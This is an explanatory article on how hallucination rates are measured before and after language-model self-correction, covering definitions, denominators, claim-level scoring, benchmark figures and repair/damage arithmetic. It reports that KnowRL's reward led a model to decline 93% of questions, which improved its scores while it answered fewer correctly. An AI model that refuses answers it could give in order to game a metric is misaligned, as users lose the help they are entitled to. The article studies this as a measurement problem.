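# Measuring Hallucination Rates Before and After Self-Correction in Language Models

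## What is being compared before and after self-correction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. A common remedy is self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer in response to a second prompt. To test this remedy, an evaluator scores the first answer and the revised answer, then compares their hallucination rates, meaning the share of claims, answers or questions that count as hallucinated. The rate often falls, but how to interpret the fall depends on what the evaluator counted and what information the model had when it revised.

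### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its later use in summarization, where it covered anything the source document did not support, whether or not it was true, and then in open question answering, where it came to mean a false statement about the world. Both later senses are still in use. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, combines them by defining hallucination as text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context".

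The same answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not in the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the text supplied to a model dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model's answer dates it to 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the supplied text. If self-correction then changes 1998 to 2001, an evaluator who checks answers against the supplied text records a correction, while one who checks them against the company's actual history records a new error. The evaluator therefore has to choose the reference before scoring either answer and use it for both.

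Liu and colleagues build that choice into their definition. The evaluator first names a reference world, which can be a source document, a database or the official list of Nobel laureates, and a conflict policy, which settles which source prevails when two disagree. Every claim *c* in an answer *y* to an input *x* then gets one of three values: true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim comes out false:

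∃ *c* ∈ C(*y*) such that T(*x*, *c*) = false

Here C(*y*) is the set of claims in the answer and T is the function that assigns the values.

The value "unknown" is hard to classify. If a summary of an earnings report gives the chief executive's age and the report does not, the report neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The older summarization convention counts such a claim as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues' narrower rule does not. The older convention seems safer for comparing two answers, because a revision can replace a claim that contradicts the source with one that the source merely doesn't support, and the narrower rule would record this as an improvement. A hallucination is then a claim stated as fact that is false or, when the task ties the answer to a source, unsupported by that source. On an open question with no document attached, only false claims count as hallucinations.

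Not everyone accepts falsehood about the world as part of the definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separate hallucination from what they call factuality, and measure hallucination only against the model's training data and its input. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked for the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. After the Paris games of 2024 that answer is wrong, yet it agrees with the training data, so by their account the model has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to a developer, since the cure for stale knowledge differs from the cure for fabrication. It is harder to use from outside, where evaluators can rarely inspect the training data; Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia. And a reader who acts on the Tokyo answer is misinformed either way. (They also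 use "intrinsic hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input. The phrase has nothing to do with intrinsic self-correction, which comes up below.)

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving the word for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt, and putting "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe" in a separate category. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. The distinction matters for self-correction because asking a model to look for mistakes can make it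 more cautious, and the revised answer may keep the false name and put "possibly" in front of it. Under the definition above, which requires a claim to be "stated as fact", this is no longer a plain hallucination, but it has not been corrected either, so it needs a separate label. Liu and colleagues similarly say that claim extraction should keep "X is true" distinct from "X is likely true".

### One round, from question to stopping rule

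Liu and colleagues illustrate their definition with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The first answer is that Haruki Murakami won it, for novels about alienation and surrealism. A claim is one checkable statement from an answer, and this answer contains at least two. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The hallucination rate for these two claims is therefore 50% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer. Liu and colleagues ask what a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is measuring, which is unclear without knowing whether the figure counts claims or answers.

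In this example, self-correction would begin with a second prompt containing the question, the first answer and an instruction to look for errors. The model writes a critique that, if successful, identifies the winner's name as wrong. A third prompt adds the critique and asks for the answer again, and the model now names Fosse. One cycle of review and revision is called a round, and a stopping rule decides whether another follows.

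Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as an algorithm. With *x* for the question, M for the model, *y* for an answer and *f* for a critique, and leaving out the wording of the instructions, it runs:

- First answer: *y*₀ = M(*x*)
- Critique in round *t*: *f*ₜ = M(*x*, *y*ₜ)
- Revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

The same model writes the drafts, critiques them, and revises them. Madaan and colleagues include the full history of drafts and critiques in each revision prompt so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments, or when the critique contains a signal that no more changes are needed.

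Many procedures with the same name depart from this pattern. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate critique for some tasks and asks the model to revisit the question and its previous answer. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) replaces the critique with a list of factual questions. In its published example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates questions about where each politician was born, answers them (Chicago for Clinton, Boston for Bloomberg), and writes a new list that omits both and opens with Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This lowers the count of false claims, as the correction in the Nobel example did, but there a true claim replaced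 the false one, whereas here the false entries disappear and the answer contains nothing about where Clinton and Bloomberg were born.

Some current models reason at length before they answer, and may check and change a draft as they do so. This happens before the first answer exists, so it does not count as a round. In any of these procedures, the revised answer is whatever the procedure delivers, which may not be the last text the model generated. For example, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tests some set-ups in which the model must also choose between the labels KEEP and CHANGE. If it chooses KEEP, the first answer stands, even when a new candidate answer appears next to the label.

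### What information the review adds

Revising an answer well requires the ability to detect that something is wrong and the ability to produce something better. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) borrows this distinction from the psychology of metacognition. Forms of self-correction differ in how much outside help the model gets with each ability.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision that relies only on the model's inherent capabilities, without external feedback. In the Nobel example, the review prompt contains the question, the sentence about Murakami and a request to check it. If the revision names Fosse, the name came from the model's parameters, where it was already available for the first answer. Researchers disagree about how often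 models can correct themselves this way.

Externally guided correction brings in new information about whether the answer is right, such as a search result with the list of laureates, the output from running the model's code, or the verdict of a separate checker. This evidence can help with both detection and correction, since a page with Fosse's name shows that the answer is wrong and gives the right one. For the same reason, as Stav and colleagues point out, a gain under these conditions does not show that the model can recognize its own mistakes. The boundary is least clear when the outside help is just another language model. gauravanand (2026), writing on Microsoft's community site, describes Critique, a feature of the company's Researcher agent in which one model plans the task, retrieves material and drafts a report, and a second model reviews and refines the draft. The reviewer is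 a separate checker, so this counts as external guidance. But a second model that looks nothing up adds only what it learned in training, and it may share the first one's errors.

Correction with oracle labels uses the experimenters' answer key to determine whether the model's answer is correct. In their oracle test, Tao and colleagues told the model that its previous answer was incorrect, but nothing about the correct answer. Huang and colleagues, reproducing earlier work, used the label to decide when to stop, sending only incorrect answers back for revision. The model never sees the label in this setup, but revision cannot turn a correct first answer into a wrong one.

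An oracle label reveals more when a question has fewer possible answers. If the question is which novelist won a Nobel prize, "incorrect" rules out one candidate among hundreds. On a question with four options it leaves three, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class such set-ups as unrealistic because a user who already had the right answer would not need the model. Huang and colleagues make the same point. Kamoi and colleagues also hold that oracle set-ups cannot settle any of the research questions they distinguish. That seems too strong for a diagnostic like the one Tao and colleagues use. When labels identify the errors, an experimenter can test how well the model fixes them, provided nobody presents the resulting score as what a user would get.

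### Four explanations for a lower score

The hallucination rate may be lower after one round of self-correction for several reasons. The revision may have replaced false claims with true ones, such as Murakami's name with Fosse's. It may have removed claims or made them vaguer, so that the answer now credits the prize to "a celebrated novelist" and contains no false claim to count. The model may have reached the right name by luck on its second attempt, as it might have if asked the question again without seeing its first answer. Or the answer may still name Murakami, and the person or program grading it may have passed it because of a more careful tone or a tidier layout. All four can occur in the same batch of answers, and the before-and-after rates don't distinguish between them.

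Anyone who pays for extra rounds of self-correction needs each round measured separately. In the three-step procedure that Huang and colleagues tested, a plain answer takes one call to the model, one round of self-correction brings the total to three, and a second round brings it to five. Companies now also sell products with review built in. Microsoft, for example, offers Critique, which checks and improves a draft report, to Copilot customers in its early-access programme. Zhang notes that revision often runs automatically and no user compares the two versions, so if the second pass has made a good answer worse, the reader receives the worse version as the finished one.

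Zhang expresses the value of a revision policy, relative to keeping every first answer, in a form that a buyer could fill in:

value = P(repair) − λ · P(damage) − η · cost

P(repair) is the share of all answers that the policy turns from wrong to right, and P(damage) is the share it turns from right to wrong. The weight λ is the number of repairs needed to offset one damaged answer, and η is the penalty per unit of computation. Zhang sets λ to 1 and η to 0 in the experiments, so repairs and damaged answers count equally and extra generation carries no penalty. Someone looking up drug doses would want a much higher λ. A fall in the hallucination rate does not measure P(repair) or P(damage), because deleting a claim lowers the rate without turning a wrong answer into a right one.

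Which of the four explanations is right also affects what is worth buying. If the gain comes from luck, a fresh answer would provide it in one call, while a round of critique and revision takes two. If the gain comes from deleting claims, its value depends on the task. Anthropic's guide recommends deletion in its press release example, where the prompt asks Claude to find a supporting quotation for each claim after drafting and to remove any claim that has none. That suits a company that must stand behind every sentence, but not someone who asks who won the Nobel Prize and receives an answer without a name. If the grader was responding to style, the customer has paid for extra calls and received the same false claims in a more believable form.

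## Turning answers into a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, and evaluators disagree about how to count both. When a model answers in a word or two, the errors are fairly easy to count, and evaluators mostly disagree about the denominator. When it writes several paragraphs, they also have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, where to look for evidence, and how to score a claim that the evidence doesn't settle.

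### Three denominators for short answers

In tests with short answers, a grader, often another language model, compares each answer with a reference answer and usually marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, "Jon Fosse" is correct, "Haruki Murakami" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 such questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its 30 wrong answers make up 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the 80 it attempted, and 60% of the 50 it did not answer correctly. A paper could report any of these percentages as the model's hallucination rate, and self-correction affects them differently. In the table below, each hypothetical revision changes ten of the first answers and leaves the rest unchanged.

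| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Errors ÷ all questions | Errors ÷ attempted | Errors ÷ not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Ten wrong answers corrected | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Ten wrong answers withdrawn | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Ten right answers withdrawn | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 42.9% | 50% |

The error rate over all questions falls to 20% whether the model corrects ten wrong answers or withdraws them. Dividing by attempted questions instead gives correction a slightly lower rate than withdrawal. Dividing by questions not answered correctly gives withdrawal the lower rate, because a corrected answer leaves both the numerator and the denominator, while a withdrawn one leaves only the numerator. The last row is the most awkward for this measure, because withdrawing ten right answers and fixing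 nothing produces the same 50% rate as correcting ten wrong answers.

A rate with that denominator measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it doesn't know, which a buyer choosing between two models may want to know. It is a poor choice for a before-and-after comparison unless accuracy is reported too, because the questions in the denominator change between the first and revised answers.

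### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, divides by the questions not answered correctly. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. It has a fourth grade for partial answers, so the definition is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

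Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, with 79% of questions answered correctly at its highest effort setting. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. These two figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, which were 21% of the total, so the model's rate is about 57% (rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%).

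Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest rate on the current edition, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by the 1.7 billion parameters in its name, is third with 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A rate that low means the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how many right answers the model had.

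This denominator can magnify a change, as it did for two successive Anthropic models on the earlier edition. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers to 22.0% of all questions for Fable 5 and 23.8% for Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate therefore rose by nine points, while the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than two, and the two models' net scores are level.

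The net score has some advantages over all of these rates for measuring self-correction. In the table above, it is 20 for the first answers, 40 after ten corrections, 30 after the model withdraws ten wrong answers, and 10 after it withdraws ten right ones, which is probably how a user would rank them. It also gives a clear rule for guessing. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average by answering and nothing by declining, so answering raises its expected score only when *p* exceeds one half. If accuracy is the only score, a guess can never lower it. The net score's weakness is that a model that declines every question gets 0 and so beats any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

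### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain thirty claims of which ten are false, so one grade for the whole text would hide most of what an evaluator wants to know. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from the text.
2. A search engine or document index supplies passages that bear on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether those passages support the claim.

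Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the standard formulas. With T for the number of claims extracted and S for the number that the evidence supports:

- Precision: P = S / T
- Recall at K: R_K = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

If unsupported claims count as hallucinations, the claim-level hallucination rate is then 1 − P. K is the number of supported claims the evaluator considers enough for a full answer. The name "recall" overstates what R_K measures, since the formula only counts supported claims, whether or not they are the ones a reader needed.

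F1@K is there to catch deletion. Suppose a first answer contains 25 claims, 15 of them supported, and the revised answer keeps ten claims, nine of them supported. The hallucination rate falls from 40% to 10%. With K at 20, recall falls from 0.75 to 0.45 and F1@20 drops from 0.67 to 0.60, so the revision made the answer worse. With K at 10, F1@10 rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and the same revision made it better. Neither verdict is wrong, exactly. They reflect different views of how long an answer should be, and an evaluator who picks K after seeing the results can have either one. (None of these scores shows which claims changed, either; for that, somebody has to match claims across the two drafts.)

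The three best-known scoring programs differ mainly in the extraction step. FActScore, from 2023, splits biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports only precision. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) notes that a shorter answer can therefore score higher by making fewer claims. SAFE, from 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It introduced the target K and added steps that replace vague references such as "he" with names and discard claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, kept F1@K but extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It uses neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate step for vague references. It omits the relevance check because, its paper argues, the check also discarded verifiable claims.

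The rate also depends on how finely a program divides the text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a text that says France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, its population excluding overseas departments is 64.5 million. VeriScore extracts two claims from this. If only the year is wrong, the whole population claim fails and half the claims count as errors. Their own program, TriQua, counts the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as separate units, which makes four units and an error rate of 25%. They also merge repeated units, because a fact extracted twice would otherwise count twice in the denominator. A model that splits long sentences into short ones while revising could shift the rate in the same way without changing any facts, at least if the extractor follows sentence structure closely.

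As Amatya and colleagues point out, VeriScore labels a true claim "unsupported" if the search found no evidence for it, the same label it gives a false claim. On an open question, 1 − P therefore overstates the hallucination rate. This bias would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison if it were the same for both drafts, but it may not be. For example, replacing an obscure true claim with a well-known one that is also true looks like a correction, because the search engine finds more pages about the well-known claim.

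### Five training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues also compared the size of such scoring effects with the gains that researchers hope to detect. They used five published methods for training a model to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. None of these is a form of self-correction, but evaluating them also involves scoring a model before and after a treatment meant to remove errors, with the same graders and claim extractors.

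Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original set-up, and none reproduced in full. On biographies, FLAME beat standard training by 2.6 points, compared with the 5.6 its developers had published. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.68 points, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, on a smaller model and without part of the original data mixture, scored 2.64 points below its starting model.

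They then applied all five methods to one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the same model without any of this training. The common benchmark consisted of 1,000 SimpleQA questions (short factual questions, mostly too hard for a model of this size), 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies and 253 other fact-seeking instructions. No method produced a substantial gain. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose by 0.017 when irrelevant claims were excluded, which was statistically significant but a small fraction of the published improvement. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by about 18 points with FactGRPO and about 25 with FAITH.

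FAITH nevertheless had the highest precision on biographies, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model. Its training data consists of short answers, and the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to three. Each biography contained an average of 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported. With irrelevant claims removed, FAITH's advantage in precision became statistically significant (0.372 against 0.283), but its F1@20 was 0.036 against 0.325. On the other instructions, the great majority of FAITH's answers contained no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, which made the average 0.101. Leaving them out raises it to 0.781. Anyone who scores revised answers will have the same problem if the review prompt leads a model to delete nearly everything, and should decide beforehand how to score an empty answer.

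Abstention raised KnowRL's score even though the model answered fewer questions correctly. Its training reward is 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability *p* of being correct is therefore worth 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model was correct on 5.71% of the questions it attempted, compared with 2.00% for its starting model, in line with the improvement its developers had reported. The starting model declined 10.2% of the 500 questions and answered nine correctly, while the trained model declined 93% and answered two correctly.

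Only the number of correct answers shows that the model became less useful. None of the hallucination rates in the first table would have shown this. Wrong answers fell from 88% to under 7% of all 500 questions. The net score would not have shown it either, since it rose from −86 to −6.

FLAME is a milder case. On the 1,000 SimpleQA questions of the common benchmark, its wrong answers fell from 154 to 117 and its correct answers from 34 to 32, because it declined to answer more often. A user might welcome that trade, but a researcher who reported only that accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% would give readers the false impression that the model had more facts to draw on.

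Several scoring choices moved the results further than most of the training did:

- **Relevance.** VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that have nothing to do with the request. Filtering these out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other instructions, for the methods that wrote at length.
- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article in place of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the same methods, and changed their ranking.
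- **The value of K.** Amatya and colleagues set K from the median number of claims in a pool of models. Changing the pool shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.
- **The grader.** A second grading model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, although the large losses of FAITH and FactGRPO remained.

Repeating a measurement also changes it. Two VeriScore runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FactAlign, which uses SAFE, they scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and got results 1.5 points apart, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to +5.04. The gain they had first measured for FactAlign, 2.72 points, lies inside that interval. So they scored both models again in a single session on the same 190 prompts, and the gain was 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28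 to 4.15. Evaluators of self-correction can easily score first and revised answers in a single session too, since both respond to the same prompts.

To check VeriScore's accuracy, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50 between the two people and 0.65 between VeriScore and the consensus. VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. Where the two people agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those shares held for all the biographies, about 43% of the untrained model's claims would lack support, rather than the 65% VeriScore reported. The relevance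 filter also removed many claims wrongly. It was correct in 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the 4 to 15 points above.

The study doesn't show that the five methods are useless, because the model was small, each method had one training run, and FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training. Amatya and colleagues say that flat scores on these metrics do not rule out real gains in factuality. The finding about measurement is better supported, because it comes largely from rescoring existing answers. A change of search engine or a second run of the extractor can easily produce a two-point fall in the hallucination rate after self-correction, unless the evaluator holds all of that fixed and scores the drafts in pairs.

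### OpenAI's published rate for GPT-6 Astra

Developers often publish hallucination rates with too little detail for a reader to check any of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model in September 2026, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's score began at 4.2%, dropped to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next evening, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the run. Noise of that size is about half of a 4.2% rate.

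Forlini also quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the model's system card (the technical document published with a release) gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

The text of the hallucinations section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains only part of how the rates were measured. It describes a test on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use. The unit of measurement and the source of the questions are clear, but the text does not give the number of conversations, who graded the answers or what evidence the grader had. It describes the result in words,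 as "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol.

The 4.2% may not come from this test. The launch post lists the figure in its table of alignment results, and elsewhere mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which concerns misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities. The post says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, or 2.9. The published rate may therefore have little to do with facts about the world, though OpenAI doesn't say so and the match could be a coincidence.

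The first measure in the card, whether an answer contains any error, also depends heavily on answer length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 25 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance. A model that wrote ten claims instead of 25 would therefore appear more than twice as reliable. OpenAI reports average answer lengths beside the health scores in the same card, but not in the text on hallucinations.

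## Counting repaired errors and new errors over several rounds

A fall in the hallucination rate reflects the errors that revision removed minus the errors it added. To count the two separately, an evaluator has to grade the same questions before and after revision and keep both grades for each one. Most researchers who have done this used maths problems, puzzles or other questions with a single right answer, so their results apply only partly to false claims in long texts.

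### Four outcomes and two rates

If every answer is either right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Two rates summarize them:

- Repair rate = (wrong to right) / (wrong to right + wrong to wrong)
- Damage rate = (right to wrong) / (right to right + right to wrong)

The repair rate is therefore the share of initially wrong answers that were corrected, and the damage rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong. P(repair) and P(damage) in Zhang's value formula are instead shares of all answers.

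Zhang's counts for two open models show why an evaluator needs both rates. Llama-3.1-8B answered grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ about short passages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
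| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The two models had the same repair rate, and revision spoiled a much smaller share of the larger model's right answers. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. The smaller model gained 25.5 points, even though revision spoiled almost a fifth of its right answers.

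A net change near zero is just as ambiguous. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision because it neither repaired nor damaged any answers. On the same problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and damaged 31, going from 1,220 right answers to 1,216.

When a paper reports only the total number of correct answers before and after self-correction, a reader can sometimes put bounds on the numbers of repaired and new errors. Reitich (2026) does this in *Correction and Corruption* for the experiments of Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's correct answers to 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model repaired between zero and nine errors, a repair rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and introduced between eight and 17. In the version where oracle labels prevented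 the model from revising correct answers, the total rose from 191 to 195, so the model repaired exactly four errors.

### The break-even point

With *p* for the initial accuracy, *r* for the repair rate and *d* for the damage rate, the change in accuracy after one round is:

change = (1 − *p*) · *r* − *p* · *d*

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any set of paired grades. The change is positive only if *r*/*d* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Reitich points out that this threshold is 3 for a model with 75% accuracy and 19 for a model with 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a loss even if the model fixes every mistake.

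Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrive at the same rule and apply it to seven models on three sets of maths and reasoning questions. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and made no difference for o4-mini. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. They report that a damage rate of 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from the rest. That threshold may hold for their sample, but it can't hold generally, because the break-even damage rate depends on a model's initial accuracy and repair rate. With a repair rate of 20%, the break-even damage rate is 8.6% for a model with 70% accuracy and 1.1% for a model with 95%.

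When the review prompt required GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. One round with a 2% damage rate cannot cause a loss of more than two points, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.

### From one round to many

The equation for repeated rounds comes from a group that uses different names for the same rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, defined the confidence level, CL, as the share of right answers that stay right, which is one minus the damage rate. Their critique score, CS, is the repair rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, then applied both rates over and over. The right answers after round *t* are those that were already right and survived, plus those that were wrong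 and got repaired:

Accₜ = CL · Accₜ₋₁ + CS · (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

If accuracy settles at some level U, another round leaves it there, so U = CL · U + CS · (1 − U). Solving for U gives the limit:

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

The denominator is the damage rate plus the repair rate, so the limit is the repair rate's share of that sum. Subtracting U from both sides of the first equation gives:

Accₜ − U = (CL − CS) · (Accₜ₋₁ − U)

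Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor, α = CL − CS, and after *t* rounds:

Accₜ = U − αᵗ · (U − Acc₀)

The initial accuracy, Acc₀, affects how much the model's accuracy changes over the rounds but not the limit it approaches, U. Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound, but this is accurate only for a model that starts below it, because a model that starts above U gets worse with every round.

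If CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, the limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80% accuracy, and α is 0.75. On 1,000 questions, a model that starts with 300 errors repairs 60 of them in one round and makes 35 right answers wrong, so its error rate falls from 30% to 27.5%. A model that starts with 100 errors repairs 20 and makes 45 right answers wrong, so its error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The table shows further rounds for both models, along with the same two starting points when CL = 1.

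| Error rate after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL = 0.95, CS = 0.20 | 30% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 20% |
| CL = 0.95, CS = 0.20 | 10% | 12.5% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 17.6% | 20% |
| CL = 1, CS = 0.20 | 30% | 24.0% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 0% |
| CL = 1, CS = 0.20 | 10% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model keeps changing its answers even after its error rate levels off at 20%. Each round, it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong answers. These changes cancel out because each affects 4% of all questions. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on its answers.

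CL = 1 is the oracle case, in which revision stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key. The closed form becomes Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ · (1 − Acc₀), and accuracy climbs towards 100% for any repair rate above zero. The model's ability to fix mistakes is the same in all four rows.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with eight datasets and five rounds of revision. The review prompt asked the question again. They estimated both rates from a single round and found that accuracy in later rounds stayed close to the predicted curve. They also gave Llama3-8B-Instruct sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same level each time.

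In the 2024 measurements on GSM8K, one model started below its limit and another started above it. Yang and colleagues measured a CL of 91.7% and a CS of 44.9% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, which puts its limit at about 84%. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% in one round. GPT-4 Turbo had a CL of 96.8% and a CS of 23.9%, for a limit of about 88%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

### Puzzles and exam questions

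Stav and colleagues published all four outcomes for five models after one round of intrinsic self-correction. They set the sampling temperature to 0 to limit random variation between runs. They tested the gains with McNemar's test, which compares the number of repaired answers with the number of damaged ones.

Two of their benchmarks, satisfiability puzzles and Humanity's Last Exam, make a useful contrast. In a satisfiability puzzle, the model receives a list of logical clauses and must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. Finding an assignment is hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions, from which Stav and colleagues used multiple-choice ones without images. The repaired and damaged columns below are percentages of all items.

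| Model | Puzzles: accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Exam: accuracy | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
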